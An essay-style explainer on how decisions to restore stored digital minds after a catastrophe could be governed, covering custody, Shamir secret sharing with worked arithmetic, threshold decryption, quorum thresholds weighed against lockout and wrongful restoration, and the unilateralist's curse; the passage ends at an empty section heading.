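# Quorum-based and polycentric governance of decisions to restore digital minds

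## Stored minds and the decision to restore them

A digital mind is a mind that runs on a computer and has interests of its own. It might be a conscious AI system or an emulated human brain, which is a program that reproduces the workings of a particular person's brain. A stored copy is a saved state of such a mind. Someone could run the mind again from this copy, but nothing happens in it until then. Restoration means running a stored copy after some event has destroyed the running version.

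If a catastrophe destroyed digital minds on a large scale but their stored copies survived, somebody would have to decide which minds to run again, when and where. That power could lie with one authority, with a group in which enough members must agree (quorum-based governance), or with several centres that decide independently within shared rules (polycentric governance). No body with this task exists, and published work on digital minds mentions the question only in passing. Anders Sandberg, who studies the ethics of brain emulation, raised it in 2014 as one item in a list, according to the publisher's summary, Cision's *Can software suffer?*. The field that might take it up is tiny. *Some preconditions for effective digital minds governance* puts the number of full-time researchers who follow governance closely in the single digits worldwide. Most of the useful evidence therefore comes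 from cryptography, voting theory and the study of institutions that already share power in similar ways.

### How a saved mind outlasts the running one

A running mind needs continuous power and working hardware, and it will often have a network connection that an attacker can use to reach it. A stored copy can be kept in a vault on a disconnected disk. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, suggest that cyberattacks may favour attacking many targets at once through a shared weakness, and warn that in a mostly digital population "breaches could risk mass murder or alteration". Such an attack could end every running version of a mind without affecting the copy in the vault.

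Keeping copies in several places adds further protection, which Sandberg and Armstrong (2012) quantify in *Indefinite survival through backup copies*. If each copy independently has a probability µ of being destroyed in a given period, the chance of losing all N copies in that period is µ^N. With a one-in-a-hundred risk per copy, three copies reduce the chance of total loss to one in a million. A fixed number of copies still fails eventually, because a small constant risk, repeated forever, becomes a certainty. But even slow growth in the number of copies can keep the chance of indefinite survival above zero, provided the number rises with the logarithm of time at a high enough rate.

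All this depends on copies being lost independently of one another, but Sandberg and Armstrong expect shared risks to dominate in practice. Some are external, such as a disaster that reaches every site. Others come from upkeep, when the maintenance system fails to detect or replace a lost copy.

### Where things stand

Nobody knows whether or when digital minds will exist. For *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 researchers, forecasters and other specialists, defining digital minds as computer systems capable of subjective experience. The median estimates were 90% that such minds are possible in principle and 73% that somebody will eventually create one. The median probability of this happening by 2030 was 20%, rising to 50% by 2050 and 65% by 2100. Respondents thought brain simulations were the most likely systems to support experience in principle, but expected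 AI built by machine learning to do so first. Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably leans towards people who take the subject seriously. Passos-Ferreira and Chalmers found more scepticism among 247 people recruited through two consciousness conferences in 2025. In *We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind* (2026), they report that 6% selected current AI systems as a group with some conscious members, and 39% selected future ones.

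Human brain emulation looks a long way off. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) found that nobody had recorded the individual activity of more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once. The closest attempts covered about 80% of a larval zebrafish's brain and half of a roundworm's neurons. The largest piece of human brain mapped down to single synapses, the junctions between neurons, measured about one cubic millimetre. In September 2026 researchers published the wiring of a male fruit fly's whole brain and nerve cord, the largest brain map so far according to Google Research's *A connectomics milestone*. Enthusiasts soon connected the map to video games, and the neuroscientist Patrick Mineault (2026) explained in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* that this did not amount to uploading a fly.

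Zanichelli and colleagues also distinguish simulation, which matches a system's outputs, from emulation, which matches them by reproducing the causes inside the system. The distinction matters to anyone who has to check a restored mind, because lifelike behaviour is weak evidence of a faithful copy. A language model trained on someone's diary, if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, will most likely make one up. In *The digital sphinx*, Tuthill and colleagues (2026) connected a worm's wiring diagram to a virtual fly's body and trained an artificial network to translate between the two. The resulting model walked like a fly, but they learned nothing about flies or worms from it.

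For AI systems, it is also unclear which data make up the mind. Storing a model's weights, the learned numbers that determine how it responds, may not be enough. Chalmers argues in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* that the entity a user talks to is bound to the memory thread of a conversation, which the weights do not contain. Bostrom and Shulman would preferably store the full state of each running instance when it ends, or otherwise enough data to derive that state again exactly. They suggest that spending about 0.1% of the running budget on this may be reasonable.

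### Five missing months

In *Backup and Death for Humanlike AI*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel (2026) imagines Shriya, a conscious, humanlike AI neighbour who has an expensive backup made once a year. She dies in a parachuting accident, and a week later a new Shriya arrives, restored from a five-month-old backup. It seems to her that she fell asleep in March and woke in August.

The restored Shriya keeps the original's possessions, since this kind of death is not enough for anyone else to inherit. It is harder to decide whether she must keep the original's promises. If the original agreed in July to give lectures in China, the new Shriya may have no memory of agreeing and dread the idea. Schwitzgebel thinks that perhaps she should go if the backup is five months old, maybe not if it is five years old, and presumably not if it dates from childhood. If the original committed a crime in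 July, the new Shriya can argue that a duplicate who had started life in March would not be guilty of it, and that the only difference in her own case is that she was installed later. Schwitzgebel suspects that death and being the "same person" become matters of degree here. Losing five months is something like amnesia, while coming back as one's five-year-old self is much more like dying.

In the story, a friend tells Shriya what she missed. After a mass loss, the friends would also have gaps in their memories, and the gaps would differ. One spouse's backup may predate the wedding. A lender may remember a loan that the borrower, restored from an older copy, does not. Outside records would settle some of these disputes, but where no record survives, the choice of backup determines who can testify about what happened.

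### What "restore" bundles together

An instruction to restore the minds contains at least six decisions, some much more reversible than others.

| Decision | What it settles | Is it reversible? |
|---|---|---|
| Whether | Whether to run a given stored copy at all | "Not yet" is, while the copy lasts. Deletion is final. |
| Whom | Which minds to run when there is too little hardware for all | Yes for those still in storage, if copies and hardware last |
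| Which version | The latest backup or an earlier one | Only by stopping the person who is now running |
| In what order | Who returns this month and who in ten years | No. Those who return late cannot get the years back. |
| On whose hardware | Who operates the machines a mind depends on | Only if the operator cooperates and has made no secret copy |
| Under whose law | Which rules cover property, consent and protection | For the future, yes. Past treatment stands. |

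Waiting is the easiest choice to reverse, while starting a mind is much harder to undo than it looks. For the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2013), in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, the wrong lies in irreversible destruction, so deleting one copy seems at worst like property damage if others exist. But a restored mind begins to differ from its backup as soon as it runs, so switching it off after a year without saving it permanently destroys a year of somebody's life. *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (2025), a survey of people who work on long-term preservation of the dead, mentions a stronger view, held by some supporters of emulation, that any branch immediately becomes a distinct person, whose termination would be death. On either view, people who regret a restoration should pause the mind and save its new state rather than delete it.

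Choosing which version of a mind to restore is more than a technical decision. If attackers tampered with minds before destroying them, the newest backup may be corrupted, and restoring a clean copy would mean losing more time. Bostrom and Shulman suggest letting earlier saved states of a mind approve or veto later changes to it, which would mean running one version to judge another. In Schwitzgebel's more disturbing case, the restored Shriya sinks into unrelenting depression and ends her life, hoping that a third Shriya from an earlier save point will be happier. Someone choosing versions after a catastrophe could make that choice for her without her asking.

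Schwitzgebel asks whom firefighters should save if they can reach either two ordinary humans or two neighbours with seven-month-old backups. He says they should probably save the humans, because nobody can bring them back. The same reasoning would send scarce electricity after a disaster to living patients first and to stored minds later. But applying it every time would give irreplaceable people a permanent privilege, which Schwitzgebel sees as a real harm to equal rights.

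Hardware and law determine what happens to a mind after it wakes. *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* notes the fear of running on an operating system controlled by someone who does not have one's interests at heart. Bostrom and Shulman point out that a digital mind could be imprisoned, mistreated or copied against its will inside a single computer, where no one would see it. Schwitzgebel leaves open whether killing someone with a recent backup is murder. Different countries would surely answer differently, so the choice of where to restore a person also determines her legal protection.

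### Custody and authority

A custodian physically keeps the stored copies. A holder is a person or body whose consent, vote or share of a cryptographic key counts towards a decision to restore. One organisation can have both roles, but the powers are separate. A custodian with no say in the decision can still lose or destroy the copies, or secretly run one if they aren't encrypted. Holders who don't keep the copies themselves may approve a restoration that never happens because the custodian refuses or has gone bankrupt. Encrypting the copies and splitting the key among the holders helps them enforce a refusal, because the custodian cannot then run the copies on its own. It could still destroy them, which is a reason to have several custodians as well.

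The cost of storage may limit how many organisations can be custodians. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a scan of one human brain at a resolution of ten nanometres would fill 2 to 2.8 zettabytes (a zettabyte is a trillion gigabytes), though the best recent compression methods shrink such data up to 128-fold. Keeping a working model instead of the scan may be enough, and could take far less space. For a mouse, they put the scan at about an exabyte (a million terabytes) and the memory for a simplified working model at one or two terabytes. If a stored copy resembles the working model, a great many organisations could keep one. If fidelity requires the whole scan, only a few very large organisations will have custody, and a separate group of holders becomes more important as a check on them.

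The closest existing practice gives one company both custody of the stored models and authority over restoring them. Under Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation*, the AI company keeps the weights of all its publicly released models for at least as long as it exists. It also interviews models before retirement and records their preferences, without promising to act on them. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* describes the first full case. The company retired the model in January 2026 but kept it available to paying users and gave it a place to publish essays. It made no commitment to do the same for later models. Retirement is much milder than destruction, and Anthropic says it is uncertain whether its models have moral status. Still, one company chose which stored system would keep running, for whom and on what terms. If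 Anthropic failed, its commitment to keep the weights would end, and no other body would be entitled to restore the models.

### Nine holders and three arrangements

In this example, a catastrophe destroys every running digital mind and leaves one million in storage. Nine holders, three in each of three regions, have a say over restoration. A holder might be a court, a foundation or an elected official. Each survives the catastrophe with probability 0.7, meaning the holder is alive, reachable and able to act. Each is compromised with probability 0.1, meaning a faction has bribed, coerced, deceived or planted that holder. These figures are invented, and the example optimistically assumes that the holders' fates are independent. Caviola and Saad could not find a suitable criterion for what counts as one digital mind, so this example counts each stored person as one mind, however many backups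 exist.

The charter, the written rules that define who the holders are and what they decide, could allocate authority in three ways. It could give one of the nine holders sole authority. It could put all nine in a single k of n quorum, where no mind runs until k of the n holders consent. Or it could let the holders in each region restore minds without asking the other two regions.

A single body can decide quickly and is clearly accountable, but it is also a single point of failure. If the catastrophe destroys it, the result is lockout, in which the copies are intact but nobody is left who can authorise their use. Sandberg and Armstrong recommend several independent systems for managing copies for much the same reason, and the argument applies to people who approve restorations as well as to machines that replace copies.

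The other reason to divide authority is political. If one party alone decides which of a million minds return, and in what order, it also chooses the population, and therefore the workforce and the electorate. Bostrom and Shulman worry about mass-produced minds that reliably support a cause, and think one-person-one-vote would have to change if such minds existed. A faction could gain a similar advantage with existing people by leaving its opponents in storage. Bostrom and Shulman also observe that an attacker who replaces a digital population can keep the hardware intact and take over its output, so there is much to gain from seizing control. They want several stakeholders to jointly control AI security and military forces, so that no one group can use machines to take power. They do not extend this proposal to restoration, but restoration decisions carry the same danger.

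Dividing authority has drawbacks. Nine holders take longer than one to find each other, check the facts and agree, and the catastrophe may have cut off communication between them. If they refuse or never answer, each can blame the others, and a family waiting for someone's return has nobody in particular to hold responsible. Sandberg and Armstrong concede that their independent systems add complexity, and every added part can break. Letting regions act alone avoids much of the delay but brings back some of the danger, because the most careless or corrupt region can then restore whomever it likes. Two regions might even restore the same woman from different backups, leaving two copies who each have a claim to her house.

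Delay is probably the weaker objection. The stored minds do not experience the wait, just as Shriya did not experience hers, but the people who miss them or depend on their work do. A copy in a damaged building with failing power may also be lost before the holders decide. How much delay a charter can allow therefore depends heavily on how safe the copies are in the meantime.

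## How a key is split so that several holders must agree

Software encrypts a stored copy by scrambling it with a key, a long random number, and no one can read the copy without that key. If the charter requires five of nine holders to agree, the holders need to split the key so that any five of them can use it but no fewer can.

### Splitting the key and not the archive

*How to Share a Secret*, by the cryptographer Adi Shamir (1979), starts with a textbook puzzle about sharing access using metal locks. Eleven scientists want a cabinet that opens only when at least six of them are present. Each of the 462 possible groups of five must lack the key to a different lock, so the cabinet needs 462 locks and each scientist must carry 252 keys. Nine holders with a threshold of five would need 126 locks and 70 keys each.

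Shamir's solution is to split the key into shares that are useless until enough of them are combined. If the whole key stays in one guarded place, a single death, breakdown or act of sabotage can make the data inaccessible. Storing copies in several places gives thieves and traitors more chances to steal the key. Encrypting it with another key doesn't help, he points out, because that second key needs protection too.

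It makes more sense to split the key than the whole archive, because each share in Shamir's scheme is as large as the secret. The human brain scan that Zanichelli and colleagues describe would fill at least two zettabytes, so nine shares would fill at least eighteen, and every holder would have to run a giant storage site. A typical modern key takes up 32 bytes, about a line of print. Custodians can keep encrypted copies of the archive in as many places as they like, while the holders keep shares of the key.

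### Five shares of the number 11

Two points determine a straight line, three determine a parabola, and in general k points determine a polynomial of degree k − 1. Shamir hides the secret as the value of such a curve at x = 0 and gives each holder one other point on the curve. If any three of five holders must be able to recover the secret, the curve is a parabola.

Suppose the secret is 11. Whoever sets up the scheme picks two random numbers, here 4 and 7, and forms the polynomial q(x) = 11 + 4x + 7x². All the arithmetic uses remainders after division by a prime larger than both the secret and the number of holders. The prime here is 17, so q(1), which would be 22, becomes 5.

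| Holder (x) | 11 + 4x + 7x² | Share (remainder after dividing by 17) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22 | 5 |
| 2 | 47 | 13 |
| 3 | 86 | 1 |
| 4 | 139 | 3 |
| 5 | 206 | 2 |

To recover the secret, any three holders multiply their shares by fixed numbers and add the results. Holder i's multiplier is the product of j/(j − i) over every other participant j, so it depends only on who takes part. For holders 1, 2 and 3, the multipliers are 3, −3 and 1. Their shares give 3 × 5 − 3 × 13 + 1 × 1 = −23, and adding 17 twice gives the secret, 11.

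Suppose only holders 1 and 2 meet. They can work out that the secret equals holder 3's share plus 10, modulo 17, but they don't know that share. If it is 1, the secret is 11; if it is 7, the secret is 0. Each of the 17 possible shares leads to a different secret, and because the curve was random, all 17 are equally likely. Their two shares together therefore contain no information about the secret, so a faster computer would not help them. With a real key, the number of equally likely candidates is 2²⁵⁶ instead of 17.

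Shamir recommends the scheme for "mutually suspicious individuals with conflicting interests". He particularly recommends setting n = 2k − 1, which for nine holders means a threshold of five. The key can then be recovered even if four shares are destroyed, and it stays secret even if thieves obtain four of the remaining five. Raising the threshold makes wrongful restoration less likely but lockout more likely. The holders can also replace all the shares without changing the key, by drawing a new random curve through the same secret. Old shares don't combine with new ones, so regular replacement prevents a thief who steals one share a year from collecting enough to recover the key.

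### Opening one copy without rebuilding the key

Shamir's scheme is vulnerable when someone creates the key before splitting it and when someone puts it back together. In his example, a company's cheque-signing machine reads three executives' magnetic cards, rebuilds the signing key, signs the cheque and destroys the key. The executives have to trust that the machine does destroy it. If one key protected a million stored minds, holders who approved restoring one person could give a rigged machine access to all of them.

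A separate key for each mind would limit the damage. For a million minds, each holder would keep a million 32-byte shares, or 32 megabytes, which fits on the cheapest memory stick. But every new backup would need a new key, and its nine shares would have to reach the nine holders in secret.

Threshold decryption avoids that chore by using a public key, which anyone can use to lock data, and a private key, which unlocks it. When somebody makes a backup, the software encrypts it with a new key, locks that key with the holders' public key, and stores the locked key with the encrypted backup. The holders don't have to do anything at this stage. The private key exists only as shares, which the holders can use without ever assembling the key.

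The holders can also create a key without ever assembling it, through distributed key generation. Each of five holders picks a secret number, for example 2, 9, 4, 16 and 14. Each then splits that number among all five with a random parabola, as above, and every holder adds up the five pieces received. The sum of several parabolas is another parabola, or occasionally a straight line, so these totals are valid shares of the sum of the secret numbers. That sum, 45, or 11 modulo 17, is the key, but nobody has calculated it, and nobody can unless three holders pool their totals. Real protocols add checks to catch a participant who hands out inconsistent pieces.

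Unlocking works in a similar way. In one common design, the locked key comes with a number c, and someone with the whole private key, 11, would unlock it by calculating c¹¹. Holders 1, 2 and 3, with shares 5, 13 and 1, instead calculate c⁵, c¹³ and c¹ and send only the results. Anyone can combine these with the same multipliers as before to get (c⁵)³ × (c¹³)⁻³ × c¹ = c⁻²³. The design uses a number system in which c¹⁷ = 1, so c⁻²³ is the same as c¹¹. The machine that will run the mind can now read that one stored copy. The private key remains split, and the other 999,999 copies stay locked.

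Threshold encryption is an old idea, but its foundations still need work. *Threshold Public-Key Encryption* (Brzuska, Klooß and Woo, 2025) reports that nobody had made a dedicated study of its basic security definitions, although standards bodies are already working on it. The paper finds that a scheme that is secure when an attacker controls the largest permitted number of holders, one short of the threshold, may be insecure when the attacker controls fewer. An attacker who is one holder short needs only one honest holder's partial result to reach the threshold, so a definition built around that case has to assume the attacker sees none. An attacker with fewer holders might see several partial results without reaching the threshold, and those results could leak information. Anyone drafting a charter should therefore ask which definition a product meets before relying on a claim that it is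 secure.

### Where the lock and the charter disagree

The philosopher William MacAskill proposes a lock of this kind for AI in *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (Forethought, 2026). He sketches a multinational project to build AI that could do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. The nine founding members would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. "If technically feasible", the project would encrypt its models' weights and give each founder a part. Decrypting the weights would then take two-thirds of the founders, or six of the nine. MacAskill intends this to stop the US from seizing the project once it succeeds. He presents the note as unfinished and expects many of the specifics to be wrong.

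Each founder counts equally towards the lock, but votes in the project are allocated by equity. The US would hold 52% of the equity, and the other eight founders would hold 15% between them. Another 10% would be reserved for countries in good standing, and later members could buy the remaining 23%, though companies would get no vote. The US could therefore settle ordinary questions alone. Major decisions, such as releasing a model's weights, would need two-thirds of the votes. In MacAskill's summary, they would also need the agreement of two-thirds of the founders, but the draft treaty in his appendix omits that condition.

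The table compares the lock with the draft treaty, assuming that countries buy the whole 23% and all the equity carries votes.

| Who agrees | Share of votes | Can they open the lock? | Can they pass a major decision? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The US alone | 52% | No | No |
| The US and the countries that bought in | 75% | No | Yes |
| Six founders without the US | At most 15% | Yes | No |
| All nine founders | 67% | Yes | Yes, barely |

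The US and the later members could lawfully decide to release a model but be unable to decrypt it, while six smaller founders could decrypt it with no legal right to do so. Putting the founders' condition back into the treaty would fix only the US-led case, because six founders who had lost the vote could still decrypt the model.

Cryptography can bring the two closer together. Shamir suggests giving important people several shares. In his example, any three executives can sign a company cheque, or the president can sign alone. The US could likewise hold 52 of 100 shares, with 67 needed to open the lock. The project could also split the key into two numbers that must be added together, with votes controlling one and founders controlling the other, so that both conditions would have to be met.

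Some voting rules, however, are hard to enforce by splitting a key. MacAskill modelled his project on Intelsat, the international satellite organisation set up in 1964. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the US began with 60.1% of the votes but needed another 12.5% for important decisions. For some of these, the extra requirement fell to 8.5% after 60 days without agreement. Key shares can't track time, so to imitate this rule, somebody would have to keep spare shares and release them on day 60, and everyone else would have to trust that person not to release them earlier.

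Changing who must agree is also harder with a split key than with a treaty. Treaty members can change voting rules by signing an agreement, as Intelsat's did in 1973 when they capped the US vote at 40%. Changing a split key works only if holders give up their old shares. Shamir notes that a departing executive's share is gone only when even the executive can no longer retrieve it. If enough former holders secretly keep their old shares, they can still open any old encrypted copy that survives.

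### After the lock opens

A split key protects only the data encrypted with it. If an operator kept a readable copy of a mind from before the archive existed, the holders' votes don't affect that copy, and no mathematical test can prove that it doesn't exist. Decrypted minds also need hardware to run on. If nine holders unanimously released a million minds when there was hardware for only a thousand, the hardware's owner would choose which thousand to run. Once a machine has decrypted a mind, the machine's operator can copy the mind, alter it or return it to an earlier state, and the holders cannot undo their consent. MacAskill's project faces the same problem, since a model in use has to be readable somewhere. He adds kill switches at the data centres, which the leaders of all the founding members could use.

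In *Secure homes for digital people*, Paul Christiano proposes a way for a digital mind to protect itself from its operator. The person lives in a simple virtual home and chooses what to see and hear and when to pause. Before anyone else gets the program, the person applies indistinguishability obfuscation, which rewrites software so that others can run it but cannot read or usefully alter its inner workings. The operator stores the mind only in encrypted, signed form. At each step, a hidden controller inside the program checks the signature, decrypts the mind, runs it briefly and encrypts it again.

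With current methods, this might slow the mind down about ten billion times. Christiano thinks faster techniques could handle most of the computation. He would not be surprised if the slowdown eventually fell to a factor of two, but he also finds 10 or 10,000 plausible. He expects most digital people will never have such a home. The cryptography might fail, the home's software might contain a bug, or someone might talk the person into giving away their own code.

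Rewinding is harder to prevent. An operator who saves the encrypted state can try a billion different messages on the same person, restarting from that state each time, until one gets the desired answer. Christiano proposes a small tamper-resistant device that signs each input with a number it never reuses. The controller rejects any input without the next number. This only works if the device is trustworthy, and *Defensive technologies for a world with digital minds* notes that many secure-hardware designs have been broken. Christiano also outlines a version that replaces the trusted device with a small quantum computer, and thinks it has at least an 85% chance of working. It would fail against anyone with a quantum computer big enough to run the whole home. In every version, the operator can still kill the person by switching the program off.

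The numbering device blocks rewinding, so it also blocks starting an old backup. Someone who had recorded every signed input since the backup was made could bring it up to date by replaying them in order, but a catastrophe that destroyed the running mind would probably destroy those records too. The home could make an exception and allow a restart if enough holders jointly sign a statement that the running version is gone. This seems to be the most promising way to combine Christiano's idea with a quorum, but holders who were deceived about the loss could create a second copy of someone who is still alive.

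### Cryptography that has to last for decades

Faster computers don't weaken Shamir's guarantee, because it doesn't depend on any calculation being difficult. A thief with too few shares learns nothing about the key from them, even with unlimited computing power. But the cipher that scrambles the archive, the public key that locks the small keys and the signatures that holders use to identify themselves all depend on problems that nobody is known to be able to solve fast enough. In the threshold decryption example, safety requires that nobody can work backwards from c⁵ to the share 5. That is easy with numbers this small and, so far as is publicly known, infeasible on ordinary computers with well-chosen large ones, although a large quantum computer could do it.

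Such assumptions can fail suddenly. On 5 December 2026, the AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) jointly announced that each had, while testing unreleased models, found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The flaws lie in the underlying mathematics and have always been there. The companies did not name the affected systems or publish their methods. They see no immediate threat to the public, and say the findings do not affect the US government's post-quantum standards, which are meant to withstand quantum computers. Both companies still brought forward their move to those standards, from several years away to the first half of 2027.

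*NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports a warning from the US National Security Agency that adversaries are already collecting encrypted communications. Someone who steals an encrypted archive of minds can likewise keep it until the cipher fails, so even a delayed threat is serious. The custodian can re-encrypt its own copies but not the thief's, and the thief could wake a mind from the stolen archive decades later. Signatures are less urgent to replace, because a future forgery does no harm if everyone has stopped accepting the old scheme by then. *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026) attributes the faster spread of post-quantum encryption, compared with post-quantum signatures, to the risk of future decryption.

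The newer standards may also become insecure. In November 2026 Anthropic released separate results on lattices, the mathematical structures behind several of them. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a group of cryptographers, says that the new quantum attack would need vastly more computation against the actual standards than older attacks, which are already infeasible. But the group expects the attack to improve, and it recommends combining schemes based on different mathematics and building systems in which any one scheme can be replaced quickly. Otto's *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (2026) reports that the NSA's advice also treats replaceability as at least as important as strength. A few months before the lattice results, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack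 that significantly weakened HAWK, a signature scheme designed to be post-quantum, though no system in use was affected.

All this makes the clumsier method of separate Shamir keys for every mind look better. In storage, it relies only on the cipher that encrypts the copies, and it needs no public key if someone carries the shares to the holders by hand. A yearly delivery of nine memory sticks seems reasonable for an archive that may wait fifty years. For extra protection, a charter could require both methods in layers, so that a thief had to defeat both, but the holders would then be locked out if either one failed.

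A mathematically sound way of splitting a key can still fail if the software that implements it is faulty. THORChain, a cryptocurrency network, lost about $10 million in May 2026, although its operators sign transactions jointly using shares and no participant held the whole key to the stolen funds. According to the network's own report, an attacker joined as an ordinary operator and combined several minor flaws in the signing software to learn enough of the other operators' secrets to sign alone. The signature looked genuine, so the automatic safeguards did not stop the transfer. The software's original developers had already fixed all the flaws, but THORChain was running an older version, and its security team had judged that none justified an emergency upgrade.

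The network kept its funds in several vaults with separate keys, and the attacker emptied only one. To empty another, the attacker would have had to repeat the whole attack and put up another deposit worth hundreds of thousands of dollars. An archive could limit its losses in the same way by dividing the stored copies into batches and generating a new set of shares for each.

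## How many holders should have to agree

With nine shares, Shamir's method works at any threshold from one to nine, so a charter's drafters have to choose the number. His suggestion of five protects equally against lost and stolen shares. After a catastrophe, though, holders may be far more likely to die than to turn corrupt, and one failure may do much more harm than the other.

### Lockout against wrongful restoration

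In the nine-holder example, each holder survives with probability 0.7, and a faction controls each with probability 0.1. If the holders' fates are independent, the binomial formula gives the chance that exactly j of them survive:

(9 choose j) × 0.7^j × 0.3^(9 − j)

Here (9 choose j) is the number of possible groups of j holders among the nine. There are 126 groups of four, so the chance of exactly four survivors is 126 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3⁵, or 7.4%. Lockout occurs when fewer than k holders survive, so its probability is the sum of the terms from j = 0 to k − 1. For wrongful restoration, 0.1 and 0.9 replace 0.7 and 0.3, and the sum runs from k to 9 because the faction needs at least k holders. A faction may keep a dead holder's share, so this sum counts compromised holders whether or not they survive.

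| Threshold | Lockout | Wrongful restoration |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 9 | 0.002% | 61% |
| 2 of 9 | 0.04% | 23% |
| 3 of 9 | 0.4% | 5.3% |
| 4 of 9 | 2.5% | 0.8% |
| 5 of 9 | 9.9% | 0.09% |
| 6 of 9 | 27% | 0.006% |
| 7 of 9 | 54% | 0.0003% |
| 8 of 9 | 80% | under 0.00001% |
| 9 of 9 | 96% | under 0.00001% |

Raising the threshold from four to five adds 7.4 percentage points of lockout and removes 0.74 points of wrongful restoration, so it is worthwhile only if a wrongful restoration is at least about ten times as bad as a lockout. Raising it from five to six is worthwhile only if a wrongful restoration is at least about 200 times as bad. If the two are equally bad, four is the best threshold. The figures in the lockout column are also optimistic, because they assume that compromised survivors will approve a legitimate restoration. If they always refuse, lockout at five rises from 9.9% to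 21%.

Bitcoin owners face the same choice when they require several keys to spend their money. Ray and Saraswathi (2025), in *Optimal Threshold Signatures in Bitcoin*, argue that owners should choose the threshold that minimises their expected loss instead of following conventions such as two of three. In their model, the best threshold rises when keys become harder to lose or harder to steal. The nine-holder example supports only the point about loss. If the two errors are equally bad, raising each holder's chance of survival to 0.9 raises the best threshold from four to five, but cutting the chance of compromise to 0.01 lowers it to two, because there is less to guard against. Ray and Saraswathi get the opposite result for theft because they assume that better security makes each additional signature a bigger obstacle to the thief.

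They also treat two of three and four of six as equivalent, which hides the benefit of having more holders. With the example's probabilities, two of three gives a 22% risk of lockout and a 2.8% risk of wrongful restoration. Six of nine is the same fraction, but it cuts the risk of wrongful restoration to 0.006% and raises the risk of lockout only to 27%. Eleven of 21 does better than five of nine on both counts, with a 2.6% risk of lockout and about a 0.0001% risk of wrongful restoration.

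Real holders would also differ in how likely they are to survive and how easily they could be corrupted. Mouallem and Eyal (2023), in *Asynchronous Authentication*, looked for the best way to combine passwords, keys and other credentials that each have their own chance of loss or theft. Adding a few easily lost credentials to a handful of well-kept keys made a cryptocurrency wallet orders of magnitude less likely to fail, provided the rule for combining them accounted for the weakness of the added credentials. A charter might likewise include an elderly judge who is hard to corrupt but may not survive, and let her approval replace the approvals of two holders who are more likely to survive but easier to corrupt.

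### Holders who fail together

All these figures assume that the holders are independent of one another. Suppose that five of the nine live in one city, and there is a 10% chance that the catastrophe destroys it. At most four holders would then be left, so a threshold of five has at least a 10% risk of lockout. If the other risks stay the same, the total risk of lockout is 19%. Lowering the threshold to three would cut this to about 4% but bring back the 5.3% risk of wrongful restoration, so it would be better to move some of the holders out of the city.

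The computer scientists Malkhi and Reiter point out in *Byzantine Quorum Systems* that an attacker who breaks into one server may easily break into others that share its location, administrators or software. They therefore list the sets of servers that might fail together, instead of assuming that some number will fail. The drafters of a charter could likewise list holders who share a city, a government or a software supplier, and check that losing any one group would leave a quorum, though they would miss holders whose common owner is hidden.

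### When one holder is enough

With a threshold of one, honest mistakes alone can create a high risk of wrongful restoration. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes well-meaning agents who can each start a project alone, such as nations that could each cool the planet by releasing sulphates into the air. Each agent independently estimates the project's value and goes ahead if the estimate is positive. If the project is harmful and each agent has a probability p of thinking otherwise, the chance that at least one of N agents acts is 1 − (1 − p)^N. For nine holders who each have a 10% chance of error, this is 1 − 0.9⁹, or 61%. The most optimistic agent decides for everyone, and a larger group is likely to include someone more optimistic. Restoration would face this problem if several custodians kept readable copies,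 or if any region could restore anyone.

Vetoes create the reverse problem, because one mistaken holder can block a good restoration. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of the Norse god Baldr, who could leave the underworld only if everything in existence wept for him. One giantess refused, so he stayed. If each of nine holders independently has a 30% chance of opposing a good restoration, a unanimity rule will block it 96% of the time.

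They suggest three kinds of remedy. The agents can share their evidence and reasoning, although this takes time and may not produce agreement. They can also discount their own estimates, as a careful bidder does at an auction, knowing that the winner is probably the person who overestimated most. A holder would estimate the restoration's value assuming that everyone else had considered it and decided against it. In one version of their model, a lone agent should act on any estimate above zero, but each of two agents should require an estimate of 0.54 standard deviations of the error, and each of four should require 1. Discounting works even if the catastrophe has cut off communication, as long as each holder knows roughly how many others there are.

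The remaining remedy is for agents to defer to the group when they act, even if they still disagree. They could follow existing laws, hold a majority vote, or act only if they believe a majority would approve. Letting an arbitrarily chosen member decide, such as the tallest, would also remove the bias, though that person could still make mistakes. In the five-agent simulations, majority voting did nearly as well as perfect knowledge. Splitting a key among the holders makes deference compulsory because no holder can open the lock alone.

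Bostrom and colleagues concede that history gives their principle little support, a point that *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* takes up. Much progress began with people who defied their contemporaries. Most of Daniel Ellsberg's colleagues would presumably have voted against leaking the Pentagon Papers, the secret US history of the Vietnam War. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember successes better than failures, and that past societies were so deferential that some excess unilateral action helped to balance them. Neither reply removes the problem for restoration. If a majority of holders left its political opponents in storage, a quorum would prevent a lone holder from freeing them, an act similar to Ellsberg's leak.

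Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the theory but thinks existing institutions often deal with the problem. For example, a researcher can send a promising drug on to further trials despite signs of side effects, because those trials exist to catch them. He expects the curse to matter most for rare disasters, poorly regulated fields and new technologies. Restoring digital minds after a catastrophe would fit all three, so his reassurance does not apply to it.

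### Setting the threshold by the cost of each mistake

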